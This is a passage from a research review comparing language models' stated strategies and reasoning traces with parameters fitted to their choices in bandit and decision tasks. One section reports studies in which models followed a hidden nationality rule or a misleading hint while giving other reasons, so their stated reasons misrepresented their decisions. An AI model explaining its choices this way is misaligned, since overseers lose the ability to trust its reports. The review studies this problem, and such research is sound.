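| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.082 → 0.096 | −6.06 → −2.76 | 10.93 → 0.73 | 66% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.137 → 0.092 | −4.42 → −3.46 | −0.53 → 0.82 | 70% → 80% |
| o3-mini | 0.073 → 0.103 | −6.56 → −4.19 | 12.08 → −3.69 | 71% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.100 → 0.109 | −4.19 → −2.93 | 4.64 → −2.06 | 76% → 84% |
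| People | 0.168 | 0.88 | 5.45 | 77% |

φ stays negative in every model, and is −2.46 in DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning moves φ towards zero in four of the five models. In GPT-4o mini, φ becomes more negative, but β halves, and the choices determine the product βφ. That product moves from −0.75 to −0.46, so GPT-4o mini also avoids uncertain arms less when it reasons.

Without reasoning, the basic models were very predictable. Zhang's online appendix reports held-out scores for this task. For GPT-4o mini, they correspond to a typical probability of 36 percent for the model's actual choice when the equation includes only the estimated values, and 94 percent when it also includes uncertainty. An analyst who knew which arms were familiar to the model could therefore predict nearly every choice. With reasoning, the 94 percent drops to 73 percent, so the model's choices followed familiarity less closely.

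Here the exploitation rate rose along with the fitted parameters, and regret fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash's regret was 3,686 points per game without reasoning and 1,504 with it, about the same as people's (1,509). Checking other arms helps far more over 300 rounds with changing payoffs than it does over ten rounds.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to explore effectively in a directed way. The regret figures support the claim that the models without reasoning explored less effectively than people. The negative φ alone is weaker evidence, because UCB, which does explore in a directed way, also has a φ of about −10 in this task. GPT-4o mini with reasoning comes close to UCB on several measures, with a β of 0.044 against 0.057, a φ of −10.5 against −10.0, and an exploitation rate of 70 percent for both. If the model claimed to run UCB, this task alone would give little reason to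 doubt it. The two-armed task would give more reason, because UCB's φ is 1.40 there and GPT-4o mini's is 0.11.

### Which fit an explanation can be checked against

Researchers who want clean choice data often allow only a single number or letter as an answer, then collect explanations separately. The evidence above suggests that they would be comparing choices made with one strategy to explanations of another. Suppose DeepSeek-V3, told to think out loud in the two-armed task, often writes that it wants to learn more about the machine it has played less. That explanation would look false against the φ of −0.22 fitted to its games without written reasoning, but accurate against the 2.55 fitted to its games under the same think-out-loud instruction.

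A mismatch can also make a wrong explanation look right. If the same model wrote that it ignores uncertainty, that claim would roughly match its choices in games it played without writing out its reasoning, but not its choices in the games where it made the claim.

The explanation and the choices it is compared with must also come from the same amount of reasoning. The φ of o3-mini more than doubled between the low and high reasoning settings, so an explanation given at one setting is weak evidence about choices made at the other. The models in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits* could answer only with a single letter, so their choices can be used to test claims about how they play when they answer immediately, but not the reasons a model gives while thinking at length.

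### Two greedy reasons next to the fits

Zhang and colleagues print one trace each from ChatGPT and DeepSeek alongside the Gemini trace. The labels don't include the versions, but the traces probably come from GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 with the think-aloud instruction. The reasoning in both is purely greedy, since the model picks the machine with the higher average and doesn't mention uncertainty.

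For ChatGPT, this agrees with a fitted φ of 0.11. The agreement is weak evidence, however, because machine 1 had given 21 and 24 points and machine 2 only 6. The fitted values for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 both imply a probability of about 99 percent of choosing machine 1, even though DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty bonus is much larger.

An earlier choice in the same game is more informative. The trace shows that after winning 21 points on machine 1, the model tried machine 2 in round two. That switch has a probability of about 0.5 percent under GPT-4o mini's fitted values, compared with 26 percent under DeepSeek-V3's. The game may be unusual, the trace may come from another ChatGPT model, or the equation may describe round two badly. In any case, the switch needed an explanation, and the trace explains only a later choice.

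The DeepSeek trace may leave out a reason for choosing machine 2, which would explain its apparent conflict with the fitted φ of 2.55. Machine 1 had given 5 and 12 points and machine 2 had given 10, so machine 2 had the higher average and had been tried less. The filter's value estimate was 1.0 point higher for machine 2, and the fitted uncertainty bonus added another 2.1. On this reading, the trace omits the uncertainty bonus, which was the larger of the two reasons.

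The trace and the fit may still be compatible, because a player that tries each machine once and then always follows the averages can also get a positive φ, as the purely greedy algorithm with forced first tries did. DeepSeek had already tried both machines by the time of the trace, so it may have been choosing by the averages alone. Replaying the position with a payout of 8 instead of 10 for machine 2 would help test this. A player that follows the averages would then choose machine 1, but DeepSeek-V3's fitted values, leaving repetition aside, would still give machine 2 a probability of 60 percent.

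Single traces like these can illustrate a comparison, but they can't prove anything about a model's strategy. The researchers include them to show that the instruction produces step-by-step reasoning. They don't report coding the traces, so we don't know how often DeepSeek-V3 gave a greedy reason or mentioned the less-played machine. Counts across the 300 games in each condition would have been far more comparable to a group-level φ than single traces are.

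### Role, wording and length

The system prompt gives the model the role of "a real human agent" under both instructions, so the role alone can't explain the difference between them. But a model that writes out its reasoning in that role may write what a person would say and then choose accordingly. Such role-play could explain part of the shift towards human values of φ, although DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 went well beyond the human value. Running both instructions without the role would test this.

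In the basic models, the wording of the prompt and the length of the answer also change together. Asking a model to think out loud may lead it to play more carefully even if the written reasoning itself has no effect. This is less likely to be the full explanation because φ rose for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash while the prompt stayed the same. Those results still don't separate the content of the reasoning from its length, since a higher reasoning setting changes both.

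### Separating sampling from inference

A later experiment avoids the first two problems. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a task prompt that assigns no human role and compared models at low and high reasoning effort. Both conditions asked for a single-letter answer.

Their task resembles a bandit, but learning doesn't conflict with earning rewards because only the player's final answer counts. One of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased button. In most rounds, some buttons are unavailable. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and every model played at least 1,400 games in each condition.

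This design lets the researchers split a player's shortfall from perfect play into two parts. A perfect player names the right button in 68 percent of games. The sampling loss is how far below 68 percent a perfect reasoner would score if it made the final choice using only the evidence the player had gathered. The inference loss is how far the player scores below that reasoner.

In eight models that played at both low and high reasoning effort, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, high effort reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points and sampling loss by only 3.0. At high effort, the models lost more from sampling (5.1 points) than from inference (2.9), whereas people lost more from inference (5.8) than from sampling (1.5). The reduction in inference loss varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 22.8 to 2.2 points, while Grok 3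 mini's was already 1.7 at low effort and didn't improve.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted an equation to every choice. Its memory parameter is zero if all observations count equally, positive if the player forgets old ones, and negative if early ones dominate. Sharpness measures how reliably the final answer follows the evidence, and sampling gain measures how strongly the evidence guides the choice of buttons along the way. The repetition parameter plays the same part as ρ. These are the values at low and high effort:

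| Player | Memory | Sharpness | Sampling gain | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.04 → −0.01 | 0.67 → 2.06 | 0.15 → 0.63 | 1.45 → 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 → −0.06 | 0.70 → 1.74 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 1.05 → 0.09 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.34 → −0.05 | 0.25 → 1.60 | 2.04 → 0.45 | 0.55 → 0.32 |
| Grok 3 mini | −0.01 → 0.01 | 1.71 → 1.94 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| People | 0.08 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 0.06 |

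Sharpness rose in all eight models, from an average of 0.87 to 1.80, which is close to the human value. Repetition fell in every model that wasn't already at 0.05, the lowest value the fit allowed. At high effort, every model had a memory parameter within 0.06 of zero and a sampling gain far below the human value.

Two other parameters describe habits unrelated to the evidence. Choice bias is a preference for particular letters. When sampling at low effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave button A a weight of 0.74 (0.25 would mean no preference), and high effort reduced this to 0.40. Occlusion awareness, which measures how well a player avoids unavailable buttons, rose in five models and fell in three.

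The researchers also argue that longer text did not cause the improvement, because sampling would then have improved most. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per sampling choice and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. But the researchers counted tokens for this model only, and its two losses fell by similar amounts, about 6 points for sampling and 7 for inference. Their argument is therefore weaker than the averages across models suggest.

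Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both studies, and the results agree. Zhang and colleagues found that thinking tripled its β in the two-armed task and lowered its ρ in both tasks, consistent with the sharper final answers and weaker repetition in the button task. Both studies also show that reasoning models can gather information less well than people. The shortfalls differ in kind, so a single statement such as "I explore too little" would not describe both. In the button task, the best policy is to keep pressing the available button most likely to be the biased one, and the models didn't do this consistently enough. In the four-armed bandit, the negative φ indicates that models stayed too close to the arms they knew.

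Guiomar and colleagues print two traces in which gpt-oss-20b reasons about the same 15 observations, so we can compare its words with the fitted values under matching conditions. Button C had shown red five times and green twice, and button A, the correct answer, had shown red three times and green once. The low-effort trace reads "We saw C twice both RED. So C likely biased." C was red in the first two rounds, but the trace doesn't use the other 13. The fitted memory of −2.34 also favors the earliest observations, giving the second a tenth of the first one's weight and the third a hundredth.

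At high effort, the model lists all 15 rounds, counts the colours twice and picks A because 75 percent of its results were red, compared with 71 percent for C. The full count is consistent with a memory parameter near zero, but the fit doesn't confirm the stated rule, because the equation adds up evidence and doesn't compare percentages. Both methods favour A in this game. They would disagree if one button had been red on its only press and another had been red on nine of ten presses. Comparing percentages would then favour the first button, while adding up the evidence would favour the second by about 22 to 1.

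## Asking a model to describe its own strategy

A reasoning trace explains one choice. To find out how a model decides in general, researchers can ask it and compare its answer with parameters fitted to its choices. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) did this for choices such as which condo or refrigerator to pick. Its design is probably the closest so far to a test of self-reports in a bandit task.

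### Reporting weights learned from choices

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five randomly drawn weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute, and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers then fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data did not include the weights.

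The researchers next had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights behind those choices by logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the choices most probable. The fitted weights correlated with the assigned ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and report only how heavily they weighted each attribute, then averaged ten reports per character.

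No conversation contained both a choice and a report, so the models could not work out their weights by looking back at what they had chosen. Common sense did not help either, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. These are the correlations between reported and fitted weights:

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned preferences, reports by the original model | .10 | −.01 |
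| Assigned preferences, after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Assigned preferences, after further training in self-report | .74 | .75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training in self-report | .46 | .40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training in self-report | .71 | .70 |

For the third row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so the improvement isn't due to memorised answers. The reports account for 29 percent of the variation in the fitted weights at a correlation of .54, and 55 percent at .74. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about .80.

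The last two rows come from 100 new characters with no assigned preferences. The models chose for each character using their own estimates of what that character would want, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. Training in self-report also made their reports on these choices more accurate, which suggests that it taught the models something more general than how to report assigned weights.

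This result is harder to interpret than the others, though. The models' own preferences probably follow common sense, such as preferring larger condos, and another model could guess many of them. The original model's reports can't serve as a control, because it has much the same preferences. Training may have improved how the models express common-sense preferences on a scale from −100 to 100. To test this, researchers could give a different model the same training and have it guess the first model's weights.

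Plunkett and colleagues also do not establish how the models produced their reports. Training on a character's choices might have disposed the models to state matching weights without examining anything inside themselves when asked.

### The same design for a bandit task

Every decision in these experiments stands alone. Nothing that Macbeth chooses affects what he sees next, and there are no payoffs to learn from, so the results say nothing directly about learning rates, exploration or perseveration. A limited search turned up no study from 2025 or 2026 that asks a model for its strategy or parameters in a bandit, reversal or other learning task and compares the answer with a fit. (In a reversal task, the better option changes partway through.)

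The design would carry over fairly easily, because the mathematics is the same. With two arms, the choice equation that Zhang and colleagues fitted becomes

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[βΔQ + βφΔS + βρΔR]))

where ΔQ, ΔS and ΔR are machine 1's value, uncertainty and repetition terms minus machine 2's. This is a logistic regression with three attributes, whose weights are β, βφ and βρ. Researchers could give 100 fictional players random values of φ and ρ, generate their choices from this equation, and fine-tune a model on the histories and choices. They would then fit the model's choices in new games and ask it for the weights in a separate conversation.

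Random exploration needs more care because Plunkett and colleagues' characters always took the higher-scoring option, so there was no noise to report. Fictional bandit players would have to choose noisily, and the model's report would have to preserve the overall size of the weights. For example, the average human values in the two-armed task (β = 0.44, φ = 1.08, ρ = 1.08) give weights of 0.44, 0.48 and 0.48, which become about 93, 100 and 100 when rescaled so that the largest is 100. A player with a tenth of that β and the same φ and ρ has the same rescaled weights but chooses almost at random.

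The learning rate α determines Q, so it isn't one of the three weights. But under the delta rule, each payout from an arm has 1 − α times the weight of the next one, so researchers could ask the model for the weights of that arm's last few payouts. A report of 100, 70 and 49, from the latest payout backwards, would imply α = 0.3. This works even if the model exaggerates all the weights by the same factor. Researchers could also draw the players' learning rates evenly between 0 and 1, so that a textbook answer such as "0.1" for everyone would earn no credit.

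Correlation alone would also be too lenient. If three players have learning rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model reports 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is perfect even though every report is half the true value. A study would have to report the average error as well.

Instead of asking about parameters, researchers could ask the model what each arm is currently worth and compare its answers with the fitted values round by round. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025), which presents a method for recovering both parameters and values from choices, notes that the values are usually of more interest in practice.

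### Good choices before good reports

A model can learn to choose by a rule without being able to describe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on character preferences with Qwen3, a 2025 family of open-weight models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, with a correlation of about .9 between the assigned weights and those fitted to their choices. Only the largest model showed signs of learning to report the new preferences.

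In a better-tuned version of that model, the two abilities developed at different times:

| Training steps | Fitted against assigned weights | Reported against fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

The researchers trained the models only to make choices, so the models that reported accurately did so without being trained to report. The reports of the 4B and 8B models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why. A model that follows a definite rule in a bandit task might likewise describe that rule inaccurately, or even describe its opposite, and its accuracy could depend on its size and how long it was trained.

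Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. In the 32B model, the learned preferences moved to earlier layers as the reports improved. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 14B model's 40 layers, it reported its preferences much better than when they also trained later layers. They suggest that the model can apply its existing ability to put things into words only to preferences stored in early enough layers.

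They then tested whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the network. For each of 32 new characters, they trained a small add-on to the 1,000-step model and another to the 3,000-step model, and measured how much each part of each add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones, accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate reporters 0.08. This method could eventually help researchers check a report without knowing the correct answer.

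So far it distinguishes groups of models but not individual ones, because the scores overlap. Every accurate reporter was built on the 3,000-step model and every inaccurate one on the 1,000-step model, so some other difference between those two models could have contributed to the gap.

### Naming the main reason for a choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested models without first giving them any preferences. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes at low, medium or high levels. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the model's other choices and used it to calculate which attribute had contributed most.

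The fit predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, but the model named the attribute identified by the fit in only 61.0 percent of cases. They disagreed more often when the two largest contributions were nearly equal (42 percent of cases) than when one was clearly larger (11 percent).

When the model named a different attribute from the fitted one, Freedman and Toni tested which was right by removing one of them from the prompt and having the model choose again. In 314 such cases, removing the fitted attribute changed the choice 59 percent of the time, and removing the named one changed it 36 percent of the time. The fit was the better guide to what drove the choice, although the named attribute often mattered too.

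Agreement on the attribute was higher with thinking than without it in all three themes for both GPT-5 models and Qwen3. The largest rise was for GPT-5-nano on policies, from 55 to 75 percent. Ministral's agreement fell, but its thinking version is a separately trained model, and the regression also predicted its choices less well.

Gemini's stated reason was that it had played machine 1 less. Under the same method, whether that reason is right depends on which machine it played last, which is unknown. The fitted uncertainty bonus favours machine 1 by 0.64 points, while the repetition bonus favours the machine played last by 1.94 points. If Gemini last played machine 1, repetition was the largest contribution and the stated reason is wrong. If it last played machine 2, uncertainty was the only contribution in favour of machine 1, so the stated reason is right.

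### General questions about a model's character

A broader question, such as whether a model is adventurous, is easier to ask, but the answer may have little connection to the model's choices. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers about risk with play in two gambling tasks. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. The researchers used four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They steered the models by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity rather than changing the prompt, and applied the same pattern during the questionnaire and the game.

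Patterns derived from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not change play in any of 40. Patterns derived from the model's own risky and cautious choices changed play in all 16 tests and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the answers. The researchers could combine the two kinds of pattern to make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

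The questionnaire answers may still have been right. The patterns derived from choices in one game kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other, so they did not make the model more risk-seeking in general, and a general questionnaire would not be expected to detect them. For a bandit, it is therefore safer to ask a concrete question about the game itself, because the answer to "Are you an exploratory player?" may carry little information about φ.

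### When the model can read its own choices

Plunkett and colleagues kept choices and reports in separate conversations. A model playing a bandit task, by contrast, usually has the full history in its prompt, because it needs the history to play. If someone then asks about its strategy, it can infer the answer from its past choices. When a model has chosen Planet X in 97 of 100 rounds, "I tend to stay with one planet" is correct, but anyone could infer that from the same history.

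Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowledge of one's own states that others can't have in the same way. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. People know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from that behaviour. A self-report that relies only on the visible history doesn't require privileged access.

A model can seem to know its own sampling temperature when it is only inferring it from the text it wrote. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly judge whether its temperature was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared a model's judgment right after writing a sentence with the judgments of two outside readers, the same model and a different one, which were each given the prompt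 and sentence. If the writer had inside information, it should have done better than the outside readers. But writer and readers alike tended to judge by the style of the text instead of the actual setting, taking a wild sentence as a sign of high temperature.

In a bandit task, researchers would ask the model that played to report its learning rate or φ after the game, then ask a fresh copy of the model and an unrelated model to estimate the same parameter from the transcript. If all three reports are equally accurate, the player's own report adds nothing to what can be inferred from its choices. Researchers could also show the player another player's transcript and present it as its own. If the report then describes the other player, the player based it on the transcript.

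Fitted parameters are calculated from a model's choices, so a program that fits the same transcript would match them perfectly, and no self-report could do better. A self-report can add to what the transcript shows only if researchers compare it with parameters they trained into the model or with a fit to other games. For example, a model could report its φ after a single ten-round game, and researchers could compare the report with the value fitted to 300 other games. A ten-round transcript leaves an outside reader with much uncertainty about φ, so a model that knows its own tendencies should have an advantage.

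### Do models know more about themselves than outsiders do?

Experiments on privileged access have produced mixed results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. In another study, however, models' judgements about grammar matched the probabilities they gave to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

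*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model was trained on examples of its own behaviour and, separately, on examples of the other's. Training improved each model's predictions of its own behaviour, but the other model predicted that behaviour just as well after the same training. The improvement apparently came from the examples and not from any access the models had to their own workings.

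In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a model had an advantage in describing its own internal activity. They trained several models to describe which inputs activate patterns of activity taken from Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. On a harder test with raw activity, they scored 49.7 and 21.1. But Llama-3-8B, a sibling model, scored 77.0 and 49.3 on the two tests, almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B.

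The advantage therefore seems to come from being built and trained alike rather than from being the same model. In the bandit control, a sibling might do as well as the player because it has similar habits and can use what it would have done as a guide. Researchers should therefore include an unrelated model too. If the player and its sibling both beat the unrelated model, their similar tendencies probably helped. If all three do equally well, the transcript probably contained enough information on its own.

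Models do worse when they have to notice a change in their own processing. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open-weight models whether their computation had been altered. Across 78,000 measurements, none did better than chance. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer partly distinguished real alterations from sham ones. A graded question about a bandit strategy might similarly reveal more than a yes-or-no question such as "Did you explore?"

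There is stronger evidence that models can describe tendencies they acquired in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models then called themselves risk-seeking. The paper concludes that this requires privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious, because the training that made a model take risks could also have taught it to call itself risk-seeking.

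Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an accurate self-report isn't enough to show introspection. They say the report must also depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues' models reported their weights accurately and that the study had strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge instead of from monitoring the decision as it happens.

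The first condition matters more for comparing stated strategies with fitted parameters. Stored knowledge such as "I tend to repeat my choices" would be useful if it were accurate and went beyond the transcript. Singh and colleagues also show that an outside reader can be simple. In an earlier experiment, models had learned to predict labels computed from their own internal activity, which looked like introspection, but a basic classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels equally well. For a bandit task, the equivalent would be a formula that counts switches and first tries. A model whose report is no more accurate than that formula hasn't shown any special knowledge of its strategy.

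### A model that didn't mention nationality

A model's report can also mislead by leaving things out. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study online by April 2025, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on loan applications. Each description gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main experiment, the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American, though the prompt did not include this rule. The model wrote its reasoning before each recommendation. The rewards depended on the recommendation and the format, not on the content of the reasoning.

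After training, the model followed the nationality rule in about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 percent of its answers, usually in a summary of the application, compared with 42.8 percent before training. In a version where gender decided the outcome, the model mentioned gender in about 98 percent of its answers, up from 75 percent, but still rarely gave it as a reason.

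The model's recommendations mostly followed its written reasoning, however. The researchers took 1,200 reasoning traces that didn't mention nationality and changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, leaving the traces as they were. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality had still influenced what the model wrote. When two applicants differed only in nationality, the model called a yearly deficit of $1,090 a minor concern for the Canadian but a sign of financial strain for the American.

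A trace can thus affect a choice while omitting what determined it. Editing such a trace would show that the text affects the choice, but not why the model wrote it. One could also argue that the choice was already set and the trace stored it for later use. When the researchers let the model continue writing after the frozen text, the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75 percent, so the model sometimes recovered the rule from the prompt.

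Even a trace that names the right attribute can misrepresent the rule. In another version, the model had to approve applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. It discussed income at length, but described a surplus of $90 as too small to support a loan and a deficit of $940 as insignificant. A coder who only checked whether the model cited income would count both explanations as accurate.

The study tested only one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender. This can't be the only explanation, because the model also rarely cited less sensitive attributes, such as occupation, when they determined the answer. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can't strengthen a stated reason, such as "because the applicant is Canadian", if the model never gives it, because there is nothing to reward.

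### Hints that influence an answer

Other researchers put a misleading hint in a test question and check whether the model mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an early example by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models began to favour the first option in new questions, but gave other reasons for their answers.

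Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that such omissions also occur in the longer thinking text of reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that they did not count acknowledgements in the thinking text and in the final answer separately, though the two counts can differ greatly. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its thinking texts but in none of its answers.

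*Why Models Know But Don't Say* covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 percent of these cases, the model did not acknowledge the hint in either its thinking text or its answer. The type of hint made a large difference. When the hint was that a professor favoured an answer, models acknowledged it in both texts in 58.8 percent of cases. When the hint relied on consistency, they usually acknowledged it only in the thinking text.

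These percentages depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me*, models acknowledged hints in 69.7 percent of cases according to one automated method and 82.6 percent according to another. For hints based on an authority's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Counts of how often a bandit player mentions habit or uncertainty will probably have similar problems, so a second coder should check the labels.

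*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one example, a model first argued that a coin would sink in a sea of mercury. After a hint from a professor, it argued that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and changed its answer to match. The new argument may well have led to the new answer, so the trace could accurately record the last steps. But it doesn't explain why the model changed its argument, which a researcher also needs to know to understand what influenced the choice.

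### Repetition and label habits in a bandit

No hint experiment has tested whether models playing bandit tasks mention a habit of repeating choices or favouring a label. The evidence from loans and test questions suggests that they often wouldn't. Turpin and colleagues' first-option bias resembles the one in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, where models usually started with the planet that the prompt named first. Models may omit a tendency to repeat their last choice more often than they omit hints, because a hint is text they can cite, while the tendency isn't written anywhere in the prompt.

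A trace that mentions only averages therefore doesn't show that ρ is zero, and a model that never says "I chose X because it came first" may still have that bias. Researchers can test for such habits in the same way as the loan study, by changing only the suspected influence. These two histories contain the payouts from the Gemini trace in two possible orders:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
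| First history | Machine 1: −8 | Machine 2: −8 | Machine 2: 0 | Machine 2: −9 | Machine 1: −6 |
| Second history | Machine 1: −8 | Machine 1: −6 | Machine 2: −8 | Machine 2: 0 | Machine 2: −9 |

Each machine pays the same amounts in the same order in both histories, so the delta rule and the Kalman filter give it the same value and uncertainty in both. Only the last choice differs. As calculated earlier, Gemini 2.0 Flash's fitted values with reasoning give machine 1 a 60 percent chance of being chosen after the first history and 32 percent after the second. About 50 runs of each history would be enough to detect that difference. Win-stay-lose-shift predicts the opposite pattern, because both histories end with a loss.

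The researchers would also code the reasons given in the traces. If the choices shifted by 28 points but the traces cited averages and numbers of plays equally often after both histories, the models would be leaving repetition out of their stated reasons. To test for a label bias, the researchers would instead swap the machines' names throughout the history, or change the order in which the prompt introduces the machines.

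A direct question might reveal a habit that the traces leave out. Hint experiments measure what models mention unprompted, whereas Plunkett and colleagues asked about each attribute by name and got fairly accurate answers. Researchers could ask, "If both machines had identical records and you had just played machine 1, how likely would you be to play it again?" The values fitted to Gemini 2.0 Flash imply a 64 percent chance. If the model answered 50 percent, it would be denying the habit. If it answered close to 64 percent, the outside-reader control would show whether the answer reflects more than what can be inferred from the transcript.

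## How much a matching or conflicting report should count

When a model's words match its fitted parameters, the match supports the algorithm that both describe, but the support can be strong or close to nothing. Bayes' rule shows what it depends on. Suppose a model has made the choices C and given the report R, and researchers want to know whether it runs algorithm H1 or algorithm H2. The odds of H1 against H2 are a product of three ratios:

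P(H1 | C, R) / P(H2 | C, R) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(C | H1) / P(C | H2)] × [P(R | C, H1) / P(R | C, H2)]

P(H1) / P(H2) is the odds before any evidence. P(C | H1) / P(C | H2) compares the probability of the choices under each algorithm, and researchers can calculate it from fitted equations or programs. The report contributes P(R | C, H1) / P(R | C, H2), which compares how likely the model is to give this report under each algorithm, given that it made these choices.

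This example uses invented numbers. Under H1, the model adds a bonus for uncertainty, and under H2, it plays greedily with occasional random errors. Both seem equally plausible at first, but the model's choices are three times as probable under H1. The model then reports that it preferred the machines it knew less about. Among models that made these choices, 60 percent of those using the H1 strategy would give this report, compared with 20 percent of those using the H2 strategy.

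| Evidence | Ratio for the latest evidence | Odds of H1 | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Choices | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Choices, and the model says it | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Choices, and the model doesn't say it | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

In a long game, a model's choices usually count for more than its report. If H1 predicts the choices better by an average log probability of 0.02 per choice, the difference over 300 rounds is 6, a likelihood ratio of about 400. A report with a ratio of 3 adds little to that. The report matters when two algorithms predict nearly the same choices, as do greedy play and the formula that Chen and colleagues' Qwen model recited.

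### Reports that leave the odds unchanged

A model can derive its report from the game history in its prompt. Suppose its report is "I explored" whenever the history contains at least three picks of the less-played machine while it was behind. Such histories occur in 75 percent of games under H1 and 25 percent under H2, so for someone who hasn't seen the choices, the report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of H1.

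An analyst who has seen the choices already knows whether they include three such picks, and can tell what the model will say under either algorithm. P(R | C, H1) and P(R | C, H2) are equal, so the ratio is 1. If this feature is also what made the choices three times as probable under H1, an analyst who counts the report as well gets odds of 9 to 1 from evidence that supports only 3 to 1. (The outside-reader control described earlier is a way to detect reports of this kind.)

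A vague phrase has almost the same effect, but because models running either algorithm would probably use it. If 95 percent of models running H1 and 93 percent of those running H2 would say that they "balance exploration and exploitation", the ratio is 1.02, and the probability of H1 rises from 75 to 75.4 percent. The statement may well be true, but it barely helps distinguish the two algorithms.

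Asking a model the same question again doesn't necessarily add evidence. Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of about 59,000. But if the model gives the same answer ten times because it learned one description of bandit play in training, the ten answers are no stronger evidence than one.

### When words and fit agree

A model that claims to explore uncertain machines and has a positive uncertainty bonus φ may in fact follow that strategy. It may also have inferred the strategy from its transcript, or repeated standard advice about bandits that happens to fit its choices. Standard advice alone can produce a lot of agreement. If 80 percent of models claim to explore regardless of what they do, and 60 percent of models have a positive φ, the claim and the fitted φ agree in 56 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), even though the claim carries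 no information about the model's choices.

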